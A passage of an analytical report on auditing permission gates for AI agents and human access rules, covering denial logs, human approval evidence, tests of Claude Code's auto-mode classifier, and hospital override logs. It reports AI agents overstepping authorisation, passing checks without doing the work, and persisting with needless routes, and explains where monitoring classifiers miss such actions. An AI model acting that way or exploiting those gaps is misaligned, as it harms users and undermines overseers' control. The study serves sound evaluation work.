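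Sometimes a group of denials needs splitting because it mixes mistaken blocks with correct ones. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into gates, reports a case in which an agent tried to make an airline booking that the customer had confirmed. The first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the gate blocked the second because the first had used up the confirmation. If the agent had resubmitted the same booking, most owners would probably call the block a mistake. If it had changed the flight or the price, the customer should confirm again. The log would list both cases under the same task and rule.

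For the second step, one genuine success inside the policy is enough to show that a task is feasible. Failures are much weaker evidence, because the agent may have overlooked a route. If no run has succeeded, somebody has to attempt a permitted solution by hand, as Davidovich and colleagues did. Their results also show that successes need checking. In the impossible task that required a file from Hugging Face, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, and 13 trials passed by submitting the expected number. In at least one of them, the agent passed without ever obtaining the data, because the official check covered only the answer.

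The third step is a controlled comparison, and the number of runs it takes depends on the size of the effect. A fall in the success rate from 90 to 29 per cent, as on the image-classifier task, will usually show up with about ten runs on each side. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the average fall of 7.4 points on Boundary-Bench's feasible tasks, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would take about 600 runs on each side. A problem may show up sooner in cost, which roughly tripled even on the task where the success rate held steady.

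Measuring only success and cost makes almost any restriction look bad if the test contains nothing worth blocking. In a second experiment, on a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents to read but not to write. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, and the success of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. A test without attacks would have shown only the drop in ordinary success. On the phone-company tasks, which rarely require writing, ordinary success stayed at about 75 per cent while the success of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. These results suggest that an owner could keep the ban for those tasks and permit particular writes elsewhere.

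The label then depends on whether the blocked action helps with the task and whether the owner would allow it, but the test can show only the first.

A rule fault is a block on an action that would help with the task and that the owner would allow. *NOMOS* describes a clear case from a retail policy, where a rule blocked a set of tools until the agent had established the customer's identity. The set included the two lookup tools that the agent needed to do this, and the repair was to exempt them.

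A needless route is one the task does not need. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business-software agents, describes an agent that only had to report the status of an order. It asked the simulated customer for a PIN, which the task did not require, and the customer made one up. The agent tried to authenticate with it 18 times and was rejected each time. During these attempts it looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it kept asking for credentials until time ran out. Because the fault was in the agent, relaxing the authentication rule would have removed all 18 denials but made the policy worse.

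A correct block stops something the owner does not want, even if the agent's task then fails. A comparison by Palumbo and colleagues suggests that many of their denials were correct. They ran each combination of task and model four times with the rules enforced and four times without. On the airline combinations with at least one denial, success rose from 38.6 per cent without enforcement to 69.7 per cent with it. On those with no denial, it stayed at 84.8 per cent. The blocked calls included cancellations of tickets that did not qualify and additions of bags that nobody had requested, which tend to leave the booking in the wrong state. Part of the gain may come from the explanations that accompanied the denials, but success should have fallen if the rules had mostly been stopping useful work.

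Even when a block is correct, the agent's behavior may still be worth fixing. Sankar and colleagues traced 252 of 1,613 policy denials to the value of an argument in the call, and for 88 of those, a search found a similar call that the rules permitted. In 64 of those 88 cases, the permitted call was a refund to the customer's original payment method, so the agent needed to request a different refund and the rule could stay as it was.

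### One group, worked through

In one Boundary-Bench task, the agent must install a statistics package for the programming language R and use it to estimate a model. In 31 of the 36 trials under the strict policy, the network limit blocked a request to CRAN, the main public store of R packages. All 36 trials failed, whereas 88.9 per cent of trials without restrictions succeeded. These results appear to make a strong case for adding CRAN to the permitted domains.

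The second step already gives reason to doubt it. Davidovich and colleagues wrote a solution that passes under the strict policy, because a permitted Ubuntu repository carries the same package. The agents also found the package there after trying other sources, and their estimates were correct in all but two trials. They failed because part of the official check opens a new R session, which could not find the package. Each agent had installed it in a folder of its own and set the location only in its own script. The researchers' solution adds a small wrapper that gives the location to any R session.

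For the third step, the unrestricted runs are a poor comparison because they also lifted the limits on files and privileges. A more useful test would allow access to CRAN and keep every other restriction. That access would probably save the agents from searching for another source. It probably wouldn't raise the pass rate much, because the system-wide R library would still be read-only and the agents would still install the package in a private location.

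It is unclear how to label the CRAN denials. The permitted domains already include the main package stores for Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust and Perl, so the omission of CRAN looks like an oversight, and the denials look like a rule fault with modest consequences. But the owner might have meant to keep R packages out, in which case the block is correct and the Ubuntu route is a wrong allow. The policy treats two sources of the same package differently, and we cannot tell from the log which decision the owner would change.

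The failures need a different fix, such as a shared package folder that the agent can write to, or a line in its instructions about where to install packages. If an administrator added CRAN because of the 31 trials, those denials would probably stop but the task would keep failing.

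## Does a human approval show that the action should be allowed?

How well an approval shows that an action should be allowed depends on how well people can tell wanted requests from unwanted ones. A log of approvals seems to record people's opinions of requests, which a log of denials lacks. An analyst could label a command as wanted if a person read and approved it, then look for errors in the policy by comparing its decisions with such labels. Claude Code already does something similar when a user chooses "don't ask again" and a single approval becomes a lasting rule. Researchers can measure how accurately people judge requests by planting some whose right answer is known.

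### How many dangerous commands people approve

Anthropic ran such a test and published it in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the planted commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of them.

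| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have added little as a second check behind the classifier, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. The share of dangerous commands they rejected also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may be due to a change in who was answering, because testers who see 50 prompts in a session may work differently from those who see ten.

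The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default.

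In production, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for its work. A rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another design. Still, the contrast suggests that these users exercise judgement when the question is easy for them to assess.

### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval as evidence depends on how much more often people approve wanted requests than unwanted ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two rates:

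odds after the answer = odds before × ratio

approval, odds that the action is safe: 0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.1

rejection, odds that the action is dangerous: 0.136 / 0.03 ≈ 4.5

Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's requests are dangerous. If a user approves a request, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 0.9 per cent, so the approval is almost no evidence that the request is safe. If the user rejects it, the chance rises to about 4.4 per cent. A rejection is much better evidence than an approval, but about 96 of every 100 rejected requests would still have been harmless.

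This calculation combines figures from two populations. The 97 per cent comes from real users and covers all their prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless, while the 86.4 per cent comes from paid testers facing planted commands. Anthropic's announcement does not give the rate at which those testers rejected harmless commands. If real developers rejected half of all dangerous commands, an approval would multiply the odds that a command is safe by 1.9. They would have to reject about 90 per cent for an approval to multiply those odds by ten.

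Two smaller studies measured both rates in the same people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants in one group, who decided on every action separately, approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions and 40.3 per cent of the others.

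*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 decisions by 80 volunteers. Half of the decisions were on requests that broke a restriction the user had set earlier. For example, a user might allow an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent might later ask to send the auditor a file that contains the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, ranging from a short description of the action to a summary of what it would do given the earlier steps.

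| Setting | Wanted requests approved | Unwanted requests approved | Approval multiplies odds of safety by | Rejection multiplies odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (two populations) | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Simulated day with an assistant | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 10 |
| Conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Prompt with a summary of consequences | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 5.4 |

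The approvals in these two studies were better evidence that an action should be allowed than the coding agent's approvals, but still weak evidence. Everyday approvals are probably even weaker, because more than a third of the requests in one study and half in the other were unwanted, and people who often see bad requests have a reason to stay alert.

Prompts that displayed more information made approvals much more informative but hardly changed rejections. Across the four designs tested by Hossain and colleagues, the factor for an approval rose from 1.7 to 3.6 as the prompt conveyed more, while the factor for a rejection stayed between 5.4 and 5.7. Most of the gain came from adding facts such as the exact arguments, the original restriction and a log of earlier steps. Arranging the same facts into a summary of consequences cut unsafe approvals further, from 39 to 29 out of 120, but with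 so few people that could be chance. The better prompts also took longer to answer, with a median of 33 seconds for the summary against 16 for the conventional prompt. Approvals from different prompts are therefore labels of different quality, and an analyst who pools them needs to know what the user saw.

When a person approves an action labelled as unwanted, the label may sometimes be wrong. One of Yan's seven unwanted actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Yan counts the call as overreach because the task did not require it, but the intended policy probably allows an action that nearly everyone accepts. Excluding that action, participants approved 32 per cent of the unwanted requests, and the likelihood ratio for an approval was 2.9 instead of 2.3.

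### When the same request gets many approvals

Forty approvals of the same request by one person may be too little evidence to justify an allow rule. If each approval multiplied the odds that the request is safe by 1.12 and the answers were independent, forty approvals would multiply the odds by about 100. At the rate for testers who had already seen 50 prompts, each approval multiplies the odds by only 1.02, and forty would multiply them by 2.3. Even 2.3 is too high, because the answers are not independent. The same person gave all of them, and may have thought about the request once and then approved it each time without thinking about it again.

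Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and should not by themselves count as evidence of what the user wants in future. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One developer told them that the requests became familiar and "after that, I stopped caring". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, nearly half said they read requests carefully, but a fifth said they approve by default and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the first share is probably too high and the other two too low.

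Counting only careful people's approvals does not make them reliable evidence that an action should be allowed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 per cent often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none. The survey does not show why, but an analyst should not assume that a user who finds bugs in an agent's code has also read its commands.

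Approval may rise because the agent has improved, because its users have stopped reading what they approve, or both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, put the approval rate at 93 per cent, four points below the figure for August. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tries to separate these explanations in human reviews of agents' code. Reviewers approved more over time but wrote 28 per cent fewer comments on individual lines, and those whose approval rose most tended to be those whose commenting fell most. The study takes this as a sign of habit, since reviewers who had come to trust the agent could have kept inspecting its code as closely as before. This evidence is not decisive, because reviewers could also reasonably inspect work less once they trust it. In either case, an approval given without inspection provides little information for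 labelling the action, even if the approver was right to inspect less.

The time a person takes to answer can also be a misleading measure of how carefully they reviewed the request. In the same study, reviews took longer as the number of comments fell, most likely because the code spent more time waiting in a queue and less time being reviewed.

A second group of 35 participants in Yan's study set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When unwanted actions then came up for a decision, they approved 133 of 199, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action separately. Part of the gap arises because the participants most opposed to an action had already chosen "never" and so were not asked. That can't explain all of it,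 because even if participants would have rejected every unwanted action that did not reach them, they would still have approved 54 per cent of the 245 in total. An owner who reads such a log would see that users usually approve when asked, and might loosen the rule to "allow", even though a person had approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

Rejections deserve more attention, and there are few enough to read. At a 3 per cent rejection rate, 10,000 prompts produce about 300 rejections. However, users can reject the same action for different reasons. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues prefers to carry out justified deletions personally, so this user may reject a deletion only because the agent would perform it. Another user may mean that the agent must not pursue the approach at all. The log entry is the same in both cases, but a short reason recorded with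 each rejection would show which one the user meant.

### Finding what people wrongly approved

If people approve most dangerous commands, a gate can agree with their approvals and still be unsafe. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1 per cent of them. They use this figure to measure usability, which is fair because it shows how rarely the reviewer would block requests that users would approve, but a reviewer that accepted everything would score 100 per cent. To measure safety, they needed cases with known answers, and they made synthetic ones because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of the synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

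An owner who wants to know how many unwanted actions got through in real use has no list of them to check against. The owner can estimate the number by having two reviewers check the same actions and comparing what each catches, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. Anthropic's planted commands can be used to test this method because their true total is known. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people rejected, or 95.8 per cent. If people and the classifier caught commands independently, the classifier would have caught the same share of all dangerous commands, so its 937 blocks would imply a total of 978, of which both missed 35. They actually both missed 110. The estimate is too low because people and the classifier tended to catch the same commands, and any two reviewers that rely on the same warning signs will have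 this problem.

Another way is to judge sessions afterwards, when everything that happened is visible. Anthropic did this with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for this purpose. A model graded each session on how much harm an action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious from 7 upwards on a ten-point scale, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

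These are wrong allows of the kind that an approval log hides, and grading against what the user asked for comes close to applying the intended policy. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have done different work in each. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions at 2.6 times the rate of manual sessions, the two modes could have the same overall rate of serious harm. And a harmful action in a manual session may have run without anyone approving it, because users keep adding standing allow rules that let actions through without a prompt.

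### Why two tests of one classifier disagree

Automatic gates need the same scrutiny as human approvers, and tests of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode have given very different results. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The next month, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode missed 81 per cent of excessive actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 per cent of permitted ones on its AmPermBench test.

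Anthropic tested a two-stage classifier in which a fast filter errs towards blocking and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the real calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the excessive actions. Adding the second stage removed nearly all the wrong blocks but let through about five more of the 52 excessive actions, which raised the miss rate to 17 per cent. Because the set is so small, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about 9 to 30 per cent.

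In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, the user had said "clean up the PR", which does not mention overwriting shared history, or had approved a similar action earlier. In its engineering post, Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". A careless approval can therefore cause harm beyond the action it was given for, if the classifier later treats it as consent to a bigger one.

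AmPermBench consists of 128 routine maintenance requests to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ask it to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they could cover and how much is at stake. For each one, a fixed rule determines which items the user has authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond the authorisation. A second model judged each action, and a human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

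Part of the difference comes from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review by the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were excessive. On the remaining 160 actions, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones. The exemption for file edits therefore accounts for about 11 points of the gap, which is less than half of it.

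The larger reason is that the two tests collected their unwanted actions differently. Anthropic's set contains 52 actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It could not include actions that an employee approved and nobody questioned later, and people approve a great deal, so the set leans towards oversteps that are easy to notice. Ji and colleagues instead placed forbidden items right next to permitted ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel their old job for a particular ticket while the cluster also holds a colleague's job with a similar name. A reviewer has to know who owns the second job to see that it is off limits. The classifier often lacks that fact because it does not receive the output of the agent's tools.

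The rates of wrong blocks differ for similar reasons. Employees' ordinary calls are mostly routine, whereas every AmPermBench request is close to a limit. When the request concerned a high-impact environment such as production, wrong blocks rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent, while misses fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent. The classifier blocked more actions but did not get much better at distinguishing those it should allow from those it should block. Thirteen of the 22 wrong blocks came from restarting services, where the agent retried blocked commands and each retry was counted separately.

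Ji and colleagues say that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's. Both can be accurate, because a miss rate depends on the set of unwanted actions as well as on the gate. The relevant rate for an owner is an average weighted by the mix of unwanted actions in their own work. If a quarter of those actions resembled AmPermBench's and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier of spring 2026 would have missed about 33 per cent of them. To find out the mix, the owner has to draw a random sample of allowed actions and have someone judge them using facts that the gate lacked, such as who owned the job.

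## What have overrides and workarounds shown about access rules for people?

Some access rules let a person they block proceed if they give a reason. The best-documented case is hospitals, where keeping a doctor from a patient's history can endanger the patient. Hystad (2014) explains in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, that hospital record systems grant access when it is unclear whether they should, whereas most safety-critical systems refuse it. People who override a block are doing the work themselves, so they should know why they want access. Their override is therefore more informative than a habitual approval of an agent's prompt, although they have an interest in getting access.

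### Breaking the glass

Hospitals call overriding an access rule "breaking the glass", after fire alarms behind a pane that anyone can break but others will notice. Suppose a nurse tries to open the record of a patient on another ward. The system refuses, but lets the nurse continue by typing a reason and, in some systems, a password. The record then opens, often only in part and for a limited time. The system logs the event separately for somebody to check later, which makes the nurse accountable for the access.

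*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter version. The system first infers the kind of emergency from the available evidence, then issues a signed token that limits access to the smallest relevant set of records for a fixed period.

Norwegian hospitals allow two kinds of exception to their access rules. One is for real emergencies, and the health sector's security code requires the hospital to follow up each use as a deviation. The other is for legitimate work that the ordinary rules don't cover, and staff usually pick a reason for it from a list. Nearly all the overrides in the Norwegian studies are the second kind.

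### When the exception becomes routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to be considered exceptional. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative. But some reasons described a recurring need, and Røstad and Edsberg used those as starting points for new rules.

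Hystad gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). In one month, staff at eight hospitals in Central Norway used the general exception for 17 per cent of all record views and used emergency access 67 times. A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that staff used the general exception for about 15 per cent of the documents they opened.

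The thesis concluded that access rules should follow the course of a patient's care. Norway was already moving in that direction with decision-based access. The Norwegian Directorate of eHealth's *Fact sheet 14* defines this as access that requires a decision to provide care to the patient. For example, a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up a year after an operation and registers the decision. When a colleague carries out the check-up, the registered decision gives them access to the patient's record. Access still depends on the colleague's role, but working in the right department is no longer enough.

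Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway with about 6,600 users of its record system, introduced decision-based access in October 2012. Hystad obtained its exception log for August and September 2013:

| Reason | Exceptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from the patient's practitioner | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
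| Documents for authorities, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Seven other reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **33,577** | **100%** |

Much of this is office work. The trust's 588 secretaries averaged 19.9 exceptions each over the two months, together making up about 35 per cent of the total, while senior doctors averaged 7.6. Answering insurers and patients is a predictable task, and a system that registered each incoming enquiry could open the record for whoever had to answer it. For these groups, the logged exceptions do seem to reflect a gap in the rules. The log can't show whether decision-based access reduced the use of exceptions, because that would require comparable figures from before the change.

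The largest category, "internal control", is harder to interpret. People could have made ten thousand quality checks in two months, but they may also choose this reason when nothing on the list fits. Hystad asked a panel of users to rank the system's problems. They put the lack of automatic access rules first, the lack of fitting reasons second and the choice of a wrong reason third, though agreement among them was weak (0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1).

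Røstad had earlier recommended adding six reasons to the exception list in another record system, and Sørlandet's list included equivalents of four of them. A better list makes the log easier to read, but staff still have to override the system each time. To stop the overrides, the hospital has to turn the recurring reason into a rule that grants access without an override. Sørlandet also gave some staff wider standing access than it had planned, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome. Wider access also reduces the number of overrides, but it does so by creating excess permissions.

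### Reasons people type when they are annoyed

Hospitals have studied overrides most closely in prescribing software. When an order looks dangerous, or a recommended drug is missing, the software shows an alert that the clinician can override with a comment. These alerts fail in a similar way to access rules, by stopping people in cases the designers did not intend.

*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) tested whether override comments could reveal faulty alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Over 22 months, 282 alert rules fired, and 120 of them drew at least ten comments. The researchers sampled up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against the patient's chart and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning the rule had fired at least once when its own stated conditions were not met. Another 13 failed to account for something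 important in the chart, and the researchers found no fault in the remaining 45.

They then ranked the rules in three ways to see which method would have put the faulty ones at the top. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Probability of correct order |
|---|---|---|
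| Chance | about 12 | 0.50 |
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.49 |
| Share of comments with annoyed wording | 16 | 0.72 |
| Share flagged by a trained text classifier | 17 | 0.74 |

How often people commented on an alert was useless for finding faults, but the content of their comments helped. Searching the comments for a simple list of irritated words and punctuation worked nearly as well as a trained classifier. The test doesn't settle whether the rate of overrides would have worked better than the number of comments.

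The comments often pointed to the cause as well. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one, and a doctor wrote "He is on beta blocker!" The software had filed the beta blocker carvedilol under a class the rule did not check. Another rule treated a potassium result as missing if the field contained text instead of a number. After the hospital group fixed that rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

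This method works only if people give meaningful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted more than four million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7 per cent of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3 per cent, which records only that somebody overrode the alert. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5 per cent, and 68 per cent of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC". In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found many reasons that described the alert as inaccurate. In other cases the clinician deferred to a colleague, who often could not see the reason given.

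Even when people give a true reason for an override, they may not be objecting to the rule. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, recorded 742 overrides in 1,243 firings. In 650 of the overrides, the clinician chose to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Those clinicians may have agreed with the advice but received it too early. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, also from 2025, describes a similar fault in an alert about patients' home medicines, which fires if a doctor starts the review before the pharmacist has finished. The fix in such cases is to move the alert to a later step.

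Comments can expose only alerts that appear wrongly, since clinicians have no box to type in when an alert they needed fails to appear.

### Looking for a reason behind every access

Overrides occur only where a rule blocks something, and some hospitals block very little. *Everything's so Role-Specific*, an interview study of the US veterans' hospitals' move to a new record system, reports that the older system lets practically any user see all clinical data and relies on audits to discourage misuse. A single site on the new system, by contrast, could have 200 roles. Where access is open, the errors to look for are cases of access that should have been denied, and the override log records few of them.

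Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, looked for them by searching the hospital's own database for a reason behind each access. In their method, an explanation is a chain of entries that leads from the patient to the user who opened the record. Two typical templates, in simplified form, are:

```
appointment(patient, doctor)  and  user = doctor
appointment(patient, doctor)  and  same_group(user, doctor)
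```

The first template explains why a doctor opened the record of a patient with an appointment. The second extends this to colleagues such as the doctor's nurse. A human reviews any access that fits no template.

They tried this on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. On the last day, their templates explained over 94 per cent of accesses. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) still cites that figure, but most of it comes from repeat accesses, in which the same user had opened the same record before. A repeat access is only as legitimate as the first, but the templates would count a user's second look at a neighbour's record as explained.

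The templates are best tested on first accesses. Simple templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 per cent of these, although about 75 per cent concerned a patient who had some such event. The database recorded the doctor for an appointment but not the nurses who worked with that doctor. The researchers therefore grouped users who tended to open the same records, and the groups matched recognisable teams such as the cancer centre. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology orders raised the share of first accesses that the shortest templates explained from 13 to 34 per cent.

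To check that the groups did not explain every access, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed in an equal number of invented accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. More than 90 per cent of the first accesses that the chosen groups explained were real. But random pairs are easy to reject in a hospital that large. Curious employees are more likely to open the record of someone treated on their own ward, and the second template would explain that access. The method also learns the groups from past accesses, so if colleagues habitually open records they don't need, it may treat this as teamwork.

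An unexplained access is often legitimate. Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi (2015), in *Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications*, matched two days of logs from a Finnish hospital district with patients' referrals and admissions and with staff work shifts. Their software failed to confirm a connection for 1.6 to 3.2 per cent of log entries in the main clinical sectors and for 7.2 per cent in the radiology system. They then checked each unconfirmed record view in the non-surgical sector. In about 36 per cent of them, the user worked in a support service, which needs a different matching rule. In about 26 per cent, the data on the user's unit was missing, wrong or badly grouped, so these cases need better staff data.

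Some accesses look suspicious, such as when an employee opens the record of a relative or co-worker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) measures how often such patterns occur among 8 million accesses and how many of the suspicious accesses have a clinical reason. People have to judge the accesses without one, and the Swedish data protection authority IMY considers log checks ineffective unless the reviewers have guidelines on what counts as unauthorised access.

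Observed use can also guide changes to the roles themselves. In the University of Illinois' *Experience-Based Access Management (EBAM)* project, Zhang, Chen, Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin (2013) worked on revising role definitions based on the permissions people use. An explanation of an access connects it to a task, which a record of use alone does not.

### Workarounds that never reach the override log

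When an official exception is slow or unavailable, people work around the access rules. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith, Blythe and Kothari, 2015) describes clinicians who share passwords or keep working in a session that a colleague has opened. *How Users Bypass Access Control – and Why* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2013) draws on the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company, where employees without the right permission borrowed a colleague's access.

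These workarounds leave misleading entries, or none:

| What the person does | What the access log contains |
|---|---|
| Uses a colleague's login or open session | An allowed access under the colleague's name |
| Asks a colleague to fetch the information | An allowed access by the colleague, with no trace of who received it |
| Puts the work off | An ordinary access later, or nothing |
| Works without the information | Nothing |

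When someone borrows a colleague's access, the usage records become misleading about both people. The colleague appears to need a permission that the borrower is using, and the borrower appears not to need it. An analyst who removed unused permissions would then keep the wrong person's. Shift data like the data Ristimäki and colleagues collected could reveal some of this borrowing, for instance when an account is active while its owner is off duty.

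The cases in the last two rows of the table may be common. Hystad cites a 2011 survey of 206 hospital staff in which 37 per cent said they had postponed work and 25 per cent said they had not checked a patient's record before giving care. The survey links both problems to access control, but respondents also complained of slow logins, so the rules may not be the main cause.

Auditing can also deter people from opening records they need. In a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers by Andresen and Aasland (2008), also cited by Hystad, 26.5 per cent said that missing access had kept them from doing a task, and 5.1 per cent said that they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show they had opened it. A hospital that reviews overrides more aggressively may therefore see fewer of them while patients get worse care.

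### Telling a tight rule from convenience, habit and curiosity

A high number of overrides fits several explanations, and the override log alone rarely separates them. Other records can:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The rule is too tight | A referral, order or enquiry matches most of the overrides, and many people with the same job make them |
| Convenience | An ordinary route was available but slower, and overrides rise at busy times |
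| Habit | People give the same reason every time and override even when they have ordinary access |
| Curiosity | No task connects the user to the patient, who is often a colleague, a relative or famous |

At Sørlandet, for example, an analyst could compare the 4,375 overrides for authorities, legal bodies and insurers with the register of incoming letters. A rule tied to that register would be justified if nearly all of them matched a letter, but if many did not, the analyst could investigate the unmatched accesses.

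Where the proper route involves waiting, an override may well reflect convenience rather than an overly strict rule. Hospital wards keep medicines in automated cabinets, and an override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on these cabinets, attributes frequent overrides to queues, habit and confusion about which overrides are permitted. It also reports a proposal to reduce habitual overriding by having prescriptions written on time. None of these causes is a reason to loosen the rule, though a long queue is still worth fixing.

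Habitual overrides are harder to distinguish from those caused by an overly strict rule, because a rule that wrongly blocks people every day will make overriding it a habit. In the Rikshospitalet project, a third of the people who used the exception most did not consciously choose a reason. Of 17 heavy users the project interviewed, about half found the exception irritating and the other half said that one gets used to it. They may still have needed the access, but habit makes their recorded reasons unreliable, so an analyst has to establish the need from other records.

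Some staff do read records out of curiosity. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 17.6 per cent admitted to reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason, as did 13.6 per cent in a 2011 survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital. These figures count people, not readings, over an unspecified period, and a few such readings per person would hardly affect a log with 16,000 overrides a month. Curious staff may not need an override anyway, since 51.9 per cent of the Oslo respondents said they could open the records of patients they had no responsibility for. Hystad notes that hospitals often check only the exception logs, so staff with wide standing access have little reason to fear discovery.

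A pilot that ended in 2012 at the same hospital also searched ordinary accesses. Software scored about 7.3 million record views against eight patterns that might indicate snooping, such as unusual choices of patient. It gave 150 views an especially high score, and clinic managers followed up 29 of those. These low numbers don't show that snooping is rare, because an employee who looks up a neighbour being treated on the employee's own ward may match none of the eight patterns.

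## How common is permission creep in organisations, and how well is it caught?

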